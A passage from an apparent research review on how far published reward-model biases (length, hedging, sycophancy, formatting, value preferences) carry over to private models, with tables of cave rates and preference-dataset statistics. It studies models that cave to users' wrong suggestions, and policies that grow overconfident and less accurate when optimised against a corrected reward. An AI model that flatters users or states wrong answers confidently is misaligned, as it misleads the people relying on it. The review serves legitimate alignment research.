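This concentration comes largely from how researchers choose models to study. Elle chose seven high-scoring models from the RewardBench leaderboard that were feasible to run on university hardware. Shinoda and colleagues chose two small models for their high RewardBench scores, and the 70-billion-parameter model because it scored highest on that benchmark. Shapira and colleagues required models to have been included in RewardBench-style evaluations. This is a sensible way to find well-known models that other researchers can check, but it favors models that are public, small and accurate on benchmarks.

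Developers of large chatbots care more about the results of training with a reward model than about its benchmark score, but those results are harder to measure. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) call a full training run the gold standard but too expensive for routine use, so they built a benchmark and checked its metrics against the results of real training. Benchmark accuracy alone is a moderate guide to those results. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) on ten reward models, in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. A developer who chooses by training results might therefore pick a reward model that isn't at the top of a leaderboard and has different biases from the one that is.

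Leaderboard scores may also be inflated. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) argued that benchmarks with public questions and answers have become too easy to game. Wang was responding to a Skywork model trained on 40 million comparisons, which beat earlier models on every benchmark its developers tried. Skywork had not released the comparisons, so Wang looked for indirect evidence of overfitting.

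One part of the JudgeBench benchmark tells models to finish by writing their answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and removed the repeated letters from the answers, which doesn't change whether an answer is correct. Four other Skywork models lost 4.6 to 5.9 points of accuracy, but the 40-million-comparison model lost 13.6, falling from 80.5% to 66.9%, below another Skywork model. Its drop amounts to about 21 of the 154 questions. This is good evidence that the model had learned the benchmark's format, but it doesn't show how. Wang wrote that the model had possibly, but not definitively, been trained on benchmark data.

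Wang proposed labeling models by how much their developers disclose, keeping some test data private, and judging reward models by the language models trained with them. The last proposal has the strongest case, because a developer can't pass the test by memorizing answers, but it is also the most expensive.

Memorized benchmark pairs affect some bias studies more than others. Shapira and colleagues scored newly written answers, so memorization would probably not have affected their result much. It is more likely to distort a study that splits RewardBench into subsets, as Shinoda and colleagues did. A reward model that has seen the pairs can get them right even if it has a strong bias toward longer answers, so it will look less biased than it is.

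### What happens after a developer corrects a bias

Developers also read these catalogs of biases, including researchers on a project led from Alibaba's Qwen application team. Their paper, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), cites published findings on length, formatting and sycophancy as the reason for a new training method. The method penalizes a reward model for encoding these features in its internal representation of an answer. Whether Alibaba uses it for released models is unknown, but a developer with such a method could remove the best-known biases before outsiders tested for them.

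Removing a bias can create a new problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four runs at each setting. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, and scores on a multiple-choice test held steady. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Without the penalty, both figures barely changed during training. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

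The researchers propose that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges add words. Reward models already favor confident answers, so the policy becomes more confident instead of longer. They call this reward bias substitution. The experiment clearly shows that the penalty did harm, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the team did not directly test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. They also used only one policy and one reward model.

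Their mathematics shows why such side effects are hard to predict. In a simple case, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each normally distributed and measured in standard deviations. If the developer removes length from the sum, the policy's averages change by

change in confidence = −ρ(length, confidence) / β
change in quality = −ρ(length, quality) / β

where β is the strength of the KL penalty and each ρ is a correlation among the reference model's answers. Suppose that confident answers tend to be short, with a correlation of −0.3, and longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.2. With β = 1, removing length makes the policy 0.3 standard deviations more confident and 0.2 worse in quality.

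The same correction can therefore succeed with one reference model and fail with another, even though the reward model gets identical results on any fixed test set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish these outcomes in general. Researchers can only learn whether a correction worked by optimizing against the corrected reward model and checking what else changes. None of the 30 papers Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough to show that a bias was gone and that no other bias had replaced it.

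They also found that a published correction for length appeared to work across all prompts, cutting the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, and all three Skywork models switched from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones.

If a developer has corrected the published biases in a private reward model, the catalogs may therefore list biases that the model no longer has and omit ones that the corrections strengthened. Length bias is the most likely to have changed, because it is the best known. Lamparth and colleagues attribute a reversed length bias in some recent open models to their developers' efforts to balance length in the training data. The reversal made those models more likely to prefer a short wrong solution to a math problem over a long correct one. An outsider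 therefore can't be confident whether a private model is biased toward long or short responses.

### Recording a study's scope

Before applying a bias finding to a private reward model, it helps to write down the answers to a few questions. The answers in parentheses are for Shapira and colleagues' finding on agreement.

- Which reward models did the researchers test, and how large were they? (Three, from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.)
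- What kind of feedback trained them? (Human comparisons.)
- Why did the researchers choose them? (They were public, cheap to run and part of a standard evaluation.)
- Where did the prompts and answers come from? (Public factual questions with a user's guess or challenge added, and answers from two language models told to agree or correct.)
- What does the number measure? (The share of prompts on which agreement scores higher on average, not by how much.)
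- What else could have differed between the answers? (Length and tone.)
- Did anyone optimize a policy against the reward model? (Yes, with best-of-N sampling.)
- Could the developer have known about the bias and corrected it? (Yes. Research on sycophancy in preference models goes back to at least 2022.)

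## How far a bias carries from one open reward model to another

Predicting one open reward model's biases from another's is easier than predicting a private model's biases from published studies, so if the first doesn't work, the second probably won't either. The three reward models that Shapira and colleagues studied favored agreement on similar shares of prompts, but all three were small and had learned from the same kind of feedback. Newer and more varied models differ much more from one another.

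### Five reward models, the same tests

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) runs the same tests on five open reward models, which also appear in Lamparth and colleagues' work on bias correction. Three are from Skywork's V2 series and share a training pipeline but have different base models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The fourth, from Ai2, uses the same Llama base model. The fifth, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model from 2023, is far weaker than the rest, scoring 26% on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, while the others score between 70% and 89%.

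The length test used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. The researchers had a Llama model solve each problem 100 times, then picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words). They had the same model lengthen the correct solution to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should pick the correct solution over the wrong one equally often, whether it sees the short or the long version.

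The length of the correct solution affected how often all five models picked it. DeBERTa picked it 49.5% of the time when it was short, which is no better than guessing, and 83.7% of the time when it was long. The four newer models were more accurate when the correct solution was short. Ai2's model, for example, picked it 81.2% of the time when it was short and 56.2% when it was long. Fein and colleagues, like Lamparth and colleagues, attribute this reversal to the newer models' developers overcorrecting for the preference for long answers.

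The first column of figures in the table gives this change in accuracy. The others give the correlation between score and length on three further sets of answers.

| Reward model | Long minus short correct solution (points) | RewardBench 2, all answers | AlpacaEval, same prompt | GSM8K, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.611 | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | +0.465 | +0.088 | −0.024 |
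| Skywork Qwen 8B | −13.9 | +0.296 | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | −25.0 | +0.369 | −0.061 | +0.030 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −7.5 | +0.267 | +0.134 | +0.022 |

Only DeBERTa's length bias has the same sign in every column. Ai2's model looks strongly biased against long answers in the first column and biased toward them in the second. Some of this variation is an artifact. The RewardBench 2 figures pool answers to different questions, and longer answers there may be better. A small model also wrote the long math solutions, and if it made them worse as well as longer, the first column exaggerates the newer models' bias against length. The two same-prompt columns have neither problem, but the sign still differs between them for three of the five models. The direction of a reward model's length bias therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model, so there isn't a single direction to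 carry over to a private model.

The results for hedging were more uniform across models. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and checked how often the reward models still scored them above wrong answers stated plainly. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the small Qwen model.

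The study also compared wrong answers with and without the hedge. A sensible reward model would prefer a wrong answer that admits doubt, but all five generally preferred the direct one, in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and test set. The exception was Ai2's model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions. In the most extreme case, the Skywork Llama model preferred the hedged wrong answer only 0.7% of the time. The penalty for hedging also depended little on whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first. On multiple-choice math questions, the Skywork Llama model always scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one, whether or not it ranked the correct answer first.

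In two further tests, biases carried over only partly from one reward model to another. When the prompt listed the possible answers, DeBERTa leaned toward the last option and the other four toward the first. The gap in accuracy between the first and last positions ranged from zero to 37 points, depending on the model and the questions. The other test measured whether reward models favor text to which a particular language model assigns a higher probability than other language models do. All five favored text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For text typical of an older Llama 2 chat model, however, the correlation was −0.21 for one reward model and +0.16 for another.

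### Predicting a sixth model

The sycophancy results are the most useful for judging how well five open models predict another. For each reward model, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which it scored the correct option highest. They then added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and measured how often the model switched to it, which they call the cave rate. Across all the questions, this rate ranged from 24% for the larger Qwen model to 63% for DeBERTa.

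The table lists the rates by test set. GSM8K-MC is a multiple-choice version of the math problems, MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and BigBench is a mixture of reasoning tasks. The last column gives a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the rate for one more model drawn from the same population.

| Test set | DeBERTa | Skywork Qwen 0.6B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Ai2 Llama 8B | Skywork Llama 8B | Mean | Standard deviation | Interval for a sixth model |
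|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC | 86.9 | 59.6 | 25.2 | 75.6 | 51.0 | 59.7 | 23.8 | 0 to 100 |
| MMLU | 55.3 | 34.6 | 21.9 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 37.1 | 15.1 | 0 to 83 |
| PlausibleQA | 58.4 | 33.6 | 19.5 | 26.5 | 11.7 | 29.9 | 17.9 | 0 to 84 |
| BigBench | 68.7 | 54.5 | 36.5 | 55.4 | 30.5 | 49.1 | 15.5 | 2 to 96 |

The formula for the interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of models tested and s is the standard deviation of their rates. The 1 under the root stands for the variation between individual models, and the 1/n for the uncertainty about their mean. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution. It is 2.776 for five models, larger than the familiar 1.96, because five values give only a rough idea of the spread. For the math questions this works out as

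59.7 ± 2.776 × 23.8 × √1.2 = 59.7 ± 72.3

or −13 to 132. A rate can't be below 0 or above 100, so the interval rules out nothing at all. On MMLU the calculation gives 37.1 ± 45.9, and the upper limit of 83 is the only information in it.

The average rate is known much more precisely than the rate for any one model. Dropping the 1 under the square root gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean rate on the math questions, which runs from about 30% to 89%. So if these five models are a fair sample, open reward models as a group cave often on such questions, but the data can't show whether a particular untested model caves often or hardly ever.

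The formula assumes that the rates follow a bell curve, which percentages near 0 or 100 don't. A cruder calculation avoids this assumption. If all six models come at random from one population, the sixth is as likely as any other to have the highest rate, or the lowest, so the chance that it falls between the highest and lowest of the first five is 4 in 6. The observed range on the math questions, 25 to 87, is therefore only a 67% interval, although it is already very wide.

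Testing more open models would help only to a limited extent. With hundreds of models and the same spread, the interval for the math questions would still run from about 13 to 100, because most of its width comes from real differences between models.

### Why a private model is not a random sixth draw

These intervals understate the uncertainty in the prediction because they assume the private model comes from the same population as the five models, which it doesn't. The five models also aren't a random sample. Three of them share a pipeline, so the five together probably contain less information about how developers differ than five unrelated models would.

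A private model may also differ from the open ones in a consistent direction. The larger Skywork Qwen model caved less than the smaller one on all four test sets. If that trend continued, a much larger private reward model would cave much less than the open average. The evidence for the trend is too weak to rely on, because it comes from a single pair of models, and Ai2's 8-billion-parameter model caved more than the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on three of the four sets.

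The developer's own corrections are a bigger problem, and some biases are much easier to correct than others. Fein and colleagues tried a repair that needs no retraining. They subtracted a reward model's average internal representation of direct answers from its average for hedged answers, then removed the component in that direction from later representations. The average penalty on hedging nearly vanished, ending between −3.6 and 1.8 points depending on the model, and mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. A similar repair reduced the length bias.

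The repair did not work for sycophancy. With Ai2's model on the math questions, the rate of caving to a user's wrong suggestion rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and the rate at which a correct suggestion helped the model reach the right answer fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. These models seem to represent deferring to a user who is right much as they represent deferring to one who is wrong, so the repair damages both.

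A private developer who reads that reward models punish hedging can probably fix the problem easily, so the finding may no longer hold for that developer's model even if it once did. A finding of sycophancy is more likely to still hold, because the easy fix doesn't work for it. The developer could still reduce sycophancy with better training data, and the spread in cave rates suggests that some developers have done better than others. Lamparth and colleagues argue that developers who train on human preferences have to correct biases piecemeal, since many are discovered only after training. A private reward model has therefore probably been through several rounds of correction, any of which could have changed a bias that nobody was checking for.

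### What a reward model takes from its base model

Skywork's two 8-billion-parameter models went through the same pipeline, but the Llama-based model gave in twice as often as the Qwen-based one on the math questions. On PlausibleQA and BigBench, the Qwen-based model gave in more often. The base model evidently affects the result, but which one gives in more depends on the questions.

Christian and colleagues noticed this influence in 2025 while ranking one-token answers to their question about "the greatest thing ever". One developer had trained two of their ten reward models on the same preference data, one from Gemma 2 and one from Llama 3.2. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the Llama model to variants of "freedom". Their lowest-scoring answers differed even more. The Gemma model's were mostly slurs and words for violent crimes, while the Llama model's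 were mostly fragments of computer code. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

The team also had the ten models score more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, one put "Sports bra" first, and another put the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The average Kendall correlation between two models was 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Agreement with the website's visitors was lower, at 0.29.

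The base model's share of the disagreement is harder to determine. A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), puts it at just over a quarter (R² = .27), with the base model as the only explanation considered. When the 2025 study included base model, developer, size and leaderboard rank in one regression, rank accounted for nearly all of the effect and the base model's contribution was no longer statistically significant. But ten models are too few to separate these influences. Three of the four Gemma models were also the three highest-ranked of the ten, so models that shared a base model tended to have similar ranks.

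For a more direct test, the 2026 study gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The models scored answers drawn from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual achievement ("success", "ability"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "friends"). When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as expected if the models are responding to what the words mean.

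The differences were moderate, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. If both groups of ranks followed bell curves, a random rank from the higher group would be higher than a random rank from the lower group about 61% of the time. The contrast was sharper at the top of the rankings, among the tokens that training favors most strongly. The Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models' top ten included, on average, 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

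A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. This looks more like a bias toward certain words than a difference in values.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same split in the base models. Before any reward training, Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words relatively higher probabilities as answers to the positive questions, and Gemma 2 2B did the same for communion words. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions. A score computed from the two families' output probabilities was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models.

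### How much preference data it takes to remove the difference

The models in these comparisons come from different developers, so something other than the base model could explain the split. To rule that out, the team trained its own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They trained on either Skywork's public collection of about 77,000 preference comparisons or samples of different sizes from Unified Feedback, another collection.

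In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed the same. Switching to the other collection made little difference, but adding comparisons made a larger one. The table also includes a later set of runs with Qwen2.5 3B and a pair of reward models trained by another group.

| Reward models compared | Comparisons used in training | Difference in agency and communion at the end |
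|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remained, shrinking with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrowed but remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mostly faded |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remained |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another group | More than 630,000 | Remained large |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks from the number. The other group used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases.

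A large developer's preference training may override more of the base model than the study's did. The team used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A full training run might change more. The study's own models also had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, and its 106,000 comparisons are few by current standards. Skywork trained its V2 models on 26 million (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning in Practice*).

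But Fein and colleagues tested Skywork's V2 models, and even after training on 26 million comparisons, the Llama and Qwen versions differed by 26 points in how often they caved on math questions. More data may well remove a difference in which words two reward models score highest while leaving other differences in place. Nobody has published a comparable experiment with a base model the size of those behind leading chatbots.

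### Models that share a base

Knowing a reward model's base model is not enough to predict its biases. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) pretrained five copies of a small language model that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons like those in the training data. But when two reward models from different copies each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models from the same copy agreed more. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreements because it produced answers unlike any in the training data.

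In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models shared the same training data and the same frozen Gemma model and differed only in their final scoring layer, yet their scores for identical answers varied substantially. Some of that variation may be harmless, since only the differences between a model's scores matter.

Reward models with the same base seem to share the internal features behind some biases. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find those that respond to Markdown formatting, such as bold text and headings. They switched off the ten most clearly tied to formatting, then did the same in five other reward models with the same base. All five became more accurate on RM-Bench's hard pairs,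 in which the worse answer has the more appealing style.

The size of the effect varied widely between models, from a gain of 1.3 points to a gain of 28.4. The model that gained 28.4 points, Ai2's Tulu 3 reward model, also lost 37.7 points on the easy pairs, where the better answer has the more appealing style, so it must have been relying heavily on those features. A researcher who had found the formatting features in one of these models could have predicted that the others would have them, but not how much they mattered.

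Corrections for bias show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues worked out how much each comparison in Skywork's public dataset contributed to a Gemma 2 9B reward model's bias toward length and formatting. Reweighting the comparisons and retraining the model raised its accuracy on the hard pairs from 42.4% to 56.6%. The same comparison weights also worked for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, but only partly for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that a bias carries over well between models of different sizes in the same family when the preference data stay the same. An outsider studying a private reward model usually doesn't know its model family or its preference data.

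### Which findings carry over

The safest claim to carry over is that a kind of bias is common. All five of Fein and colleagues' models penalized hedging, and all five were swayed by wrong suggestions at least some of the time on every test set. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that a sixth model shares a bias found in all five. If we know nothing beforehand about how common the bias is, that chance is (5 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 86%. It should be lower for a private model if the bias is well known and easy to fix, as the penalty on hedging is.

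Studies of other models had similar results. In *Helping or Herding?*, some errors appeared in every reward model, so averaging the models' scores didn't correct them. Policies trained with these reward models wrote summaries that were too long and overused formulaic answer formats. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong AI judges, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several of them. This shows that a leading developer's model can have such biases when it grades answers, though the paper didn't test Anthropic's reward model.

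The size of a bias in one open reward model is a poor guide to its size in another, as the prediction intervals show. A statement such as "reward models cave on 60% of math questions" therefore shouldn't appear in an assessment of a private model, even with a generous margin of error. The direction of a bias is also unreliable if developers have tried to correct it, most clearly for length. Direction is somewhat safer to generalize for hedging, where the bias had the same direction in every open model.

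Preferences for particular values carry over least well. Whether a reward model ranks "freedom" above "love" depends partly on its base model, and base models differ in their values even when their developers didn't intend them to. There is no reason to expect GPT's reward model to resemble either Llama's or Gemma's in this respect.

Not knowing a private reward model's base model matters most when estimating how far a bias carries over. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say which base models their current reward models start from. They presumably use their own, in which case the reward models behind GPT and Claude belong to families with no tested members. An outsider then has to count model families rather than individual models as the evidence, which shrinks the sample. Fein and colleagues' five models come from only three families (DeBERTa, Llama and Qwen), so the multiplier on the standard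 deviation rises from 3.0 to 5.0. The families' average cave rates on MMLU are 55, 37 and 28, and the interval for a fourth family covers the whole scale from 0 to 100, so the upper limit of 83 no longer holds.

Published studies are more useful when a developer names the base model. Meta's helpfulness model started from Llama 3, so results on other Llama-based reward models are a reasonable guide to which kinds of bias to test for first. Gemma-based results are weaker evidence about Gemini, even though Google makes both, because Google's researchers got different rankings just by changing the random seed. A developer that doesn't disclose its base model can also replace it without telling anyone, so evidence about the reward model behind one version of a chatbot may not apply to the next.

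## Whether public preference data reflects private raters

An outsider who learned which base model a private reward model was built on would still need to know about its preference data. Researchers have studied the public datasets closely, but these may not show how a developer's raters chose. The public datasets often contradict one another, and the little that journalists have learned about developers' raters suggests that some follow quite different instructions from the public datasets' raters.

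### What goes into a comparison

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s in My Human Feedback?*, describe the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

P(prompt) × P(answers, given the prompt) × P(choice, given the prompt and answers)

Two preference datasets can differ in their prompts, answers or raters. A dataset of coding questions gives raters few chances to reward flattery. Raters can also choose only between the answers they see, so if both answers correct the user, the choice shows nothing about sycophancy.

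PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, both asked people to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM then collected answers from 21 language models, while Community Alignment had one model write four answers with diverse values. PRISM's answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engages with a topic like abortion. Community Alignment's answers differ in content, such as whether they mention environmental issues. A reward model trained only on Community Alignment would probably learn little about refusals, whatever the raters think of them.

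A rater's choice depends on the rater and the instructions. For its HH-RLHF dataset (2022), Anthropic asked crowd workers to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena's votes come from real users. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study how values differ. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that people asked in these different ways take on different roles, so someone voting for a personal favorite may choose differently from someone thinking about values.

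Evidence is mixed on whether preferences depend on who the raters are. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, to pick the better action in a series of scenarios, and found similar choices across the demographic groups it recorded. Movva and colleagues found that preferences in Community Alignment, which covers more countries, vary with country, gender and politics. Preferences also vary between individuals. Community Alignment's raters as a group strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs. If a few raters supply most of a developer's comparisons, their tastes could outweigh everyone else's.

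### How far public raters favor agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested a common explanation for sycophancy, that chatbots flatter users because raters prefer flattery. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and graded the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to judge whether each claim was valid and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

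| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | More agreeable answer's share of untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Community Alignment has more pairs than graded examples because its raters chose one answer out of four, and each choice makes three pairs. The last column is calculated from the others. When ties are left out, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena leaned toward agreement equally strongly. HH-RLHF has the larger gap only because it has fewer ties. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that wins 59% of the time scores about 0.36 higher than the one it is compared with, and an answer that wins 52% of the time scores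 about 0.1 higher.

Some of this agreement is appropriate, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. When the team counted only agreement with claims that should have been corrected, the gap shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. But the gap differed greatly between kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
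|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
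| Unsupported, about the user's own character | Too few | Too few | −7.7 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the idea that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter, because raters' preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This describes Community Alignment fairly but is generous to Chatbot Arena, whose voters favored agreement most when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Flattery can do real harm in such cases. The effect barely shows in the dataset's total because only 18% of the graded Arena examples involve moral or interpersonal claims, whether valid or invalid.

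The datasets also have no consistent ranking from most to least sycophantic. As the stakes rise from low to high, the gap grows from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrinks from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. When users made an invalid claim but were open to disagreement, Arena voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (−3.5), while raters in Community Alignment (+4.1) and HH-RLHF (+6.7) preferred the more agreeable one.

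The grader adds some uncertainty. It matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test answers. But when the team regraded pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena with two other models, those models matched its verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, only 54% and 61% of the time. Each overall gap had the same sign with all three graders, so the direction of the totals is fairly secure, but the figures for narrow kinds of claim are less certain.

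Community Alignment differs from the other two datasets in its raters, instructions, prompts and answers, so it is hard to say why its results differ. Language isn't the reason, because the gap in its English subset is only 0.7 points. Country may matter a little, since the gap for invalid factual claims is +10.1 points among its American raters. But that figure comes from 375 pairs representing about 125 choices, and counting each choice once gives a margin of error of about ±12 points. The same raters preferred less agreeable answers when users made contested claims about their own character (−14.2 points, from about 89 choices).

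The team examined only the raters' labels here and did not train reward models on them. Shapira and colleagues showed that even a clear lean among raters doesn't determine which way a reward model leans on average.

### Where the datasets contradict one another

Agreement is only one of the things raters reward. To find the others, Movva and colleagues built a method that discovers features on its own, and applied it to seven datasets. It works in four steps:

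1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It learns 32 features for each dataset and describes any one pair with about four of them.
3. Have a language model read pairs in which a feature is strong and describe it in words, such as "uses emojis". Discard descriptions that don't predict where the feature appears in new pairs.
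4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

On average, the features captured about two thirds of the predictive signal that a trained reward model could extract from the same data. A feature that predicts raters' choices may not cause them. The team also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the results don't show how raters treat a wrong solution to a math problem.

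Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting won across the datasets. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed.

| Feature of the answer | Raters favored it | Raters disfavored it |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal tone | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
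| Refusal of a harmful request | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena |

The datasets differ most on refusals. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning on Chatbot Arena by 31 points, more than any other feature did. The team found that the refusals in these pairs were often correct responses to toxic requests and that the winning answers often contained unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points, so generalizing from either dataset would give the wrong sign for the other.

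Raters in public datasets also differ on hedging, which all five of Fein and colleagues' reward models penalized. HH-RLHF's raters marked down by 14 points answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, and Reddit's users favored definitive answers by 8. PRISM's raters, who often discussed contentious subjects, marked down by 8 points answers that asserted a definite opinion, though they disliked a refusal to give any opinion even more. Private raters who mostly see political questions could therefore reward caution that other raters penalize.

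A preference in the data can also come from the prompts more than from the raters' values. In Community Alignment, stressing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves on the political left or center. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to those conversations. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalize sustainability in all conversations.

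Movva and colleagues also tested how easily a developer could remove the dislike of refusals. They used the Arena data to train a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B. It picked the safe answer on only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons that most strongly showed the dislike of refusals, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no loss on the benchmark's other tests. A private developer could therefore have collected votes much like Chatbot Arena's and still trained a reward model without this bias, so outsiders would need to know about any relabeling as well as the raters.

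### A small common set of preferences

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) reports that 21 categories of preference cover more than 89% of what raters want, across topics. This seems to point the other way, because if people everywhere want the same few things, public data should be a good guide to private raters.

The researchers started with 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, showed each one to GPT-4o along with the voter's choice, and asked for the likely reasons. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons. They had GPT-4o merge similar ones into 230 categories, then kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. To check the list, they asked 50 people to explain the voters' choices, and these people selected "other reasons" about 8% of the time.

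The two studies don't conflict, because the 21 categories don't imply that different rater pools want the same things to the same degree. Clarity appears in 48% of the comparisons, thoroughness in 39% and conciseness in 15%. Thoroughness and conciseness often conflict, so a list that includes both fits a pool that likes long answers as well as one that likes short ones. Humor is also among the categories, and Movva and colleagues found opposite preferences for it in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that humor matters in conversations about the arts and hardly at all in those about computing.

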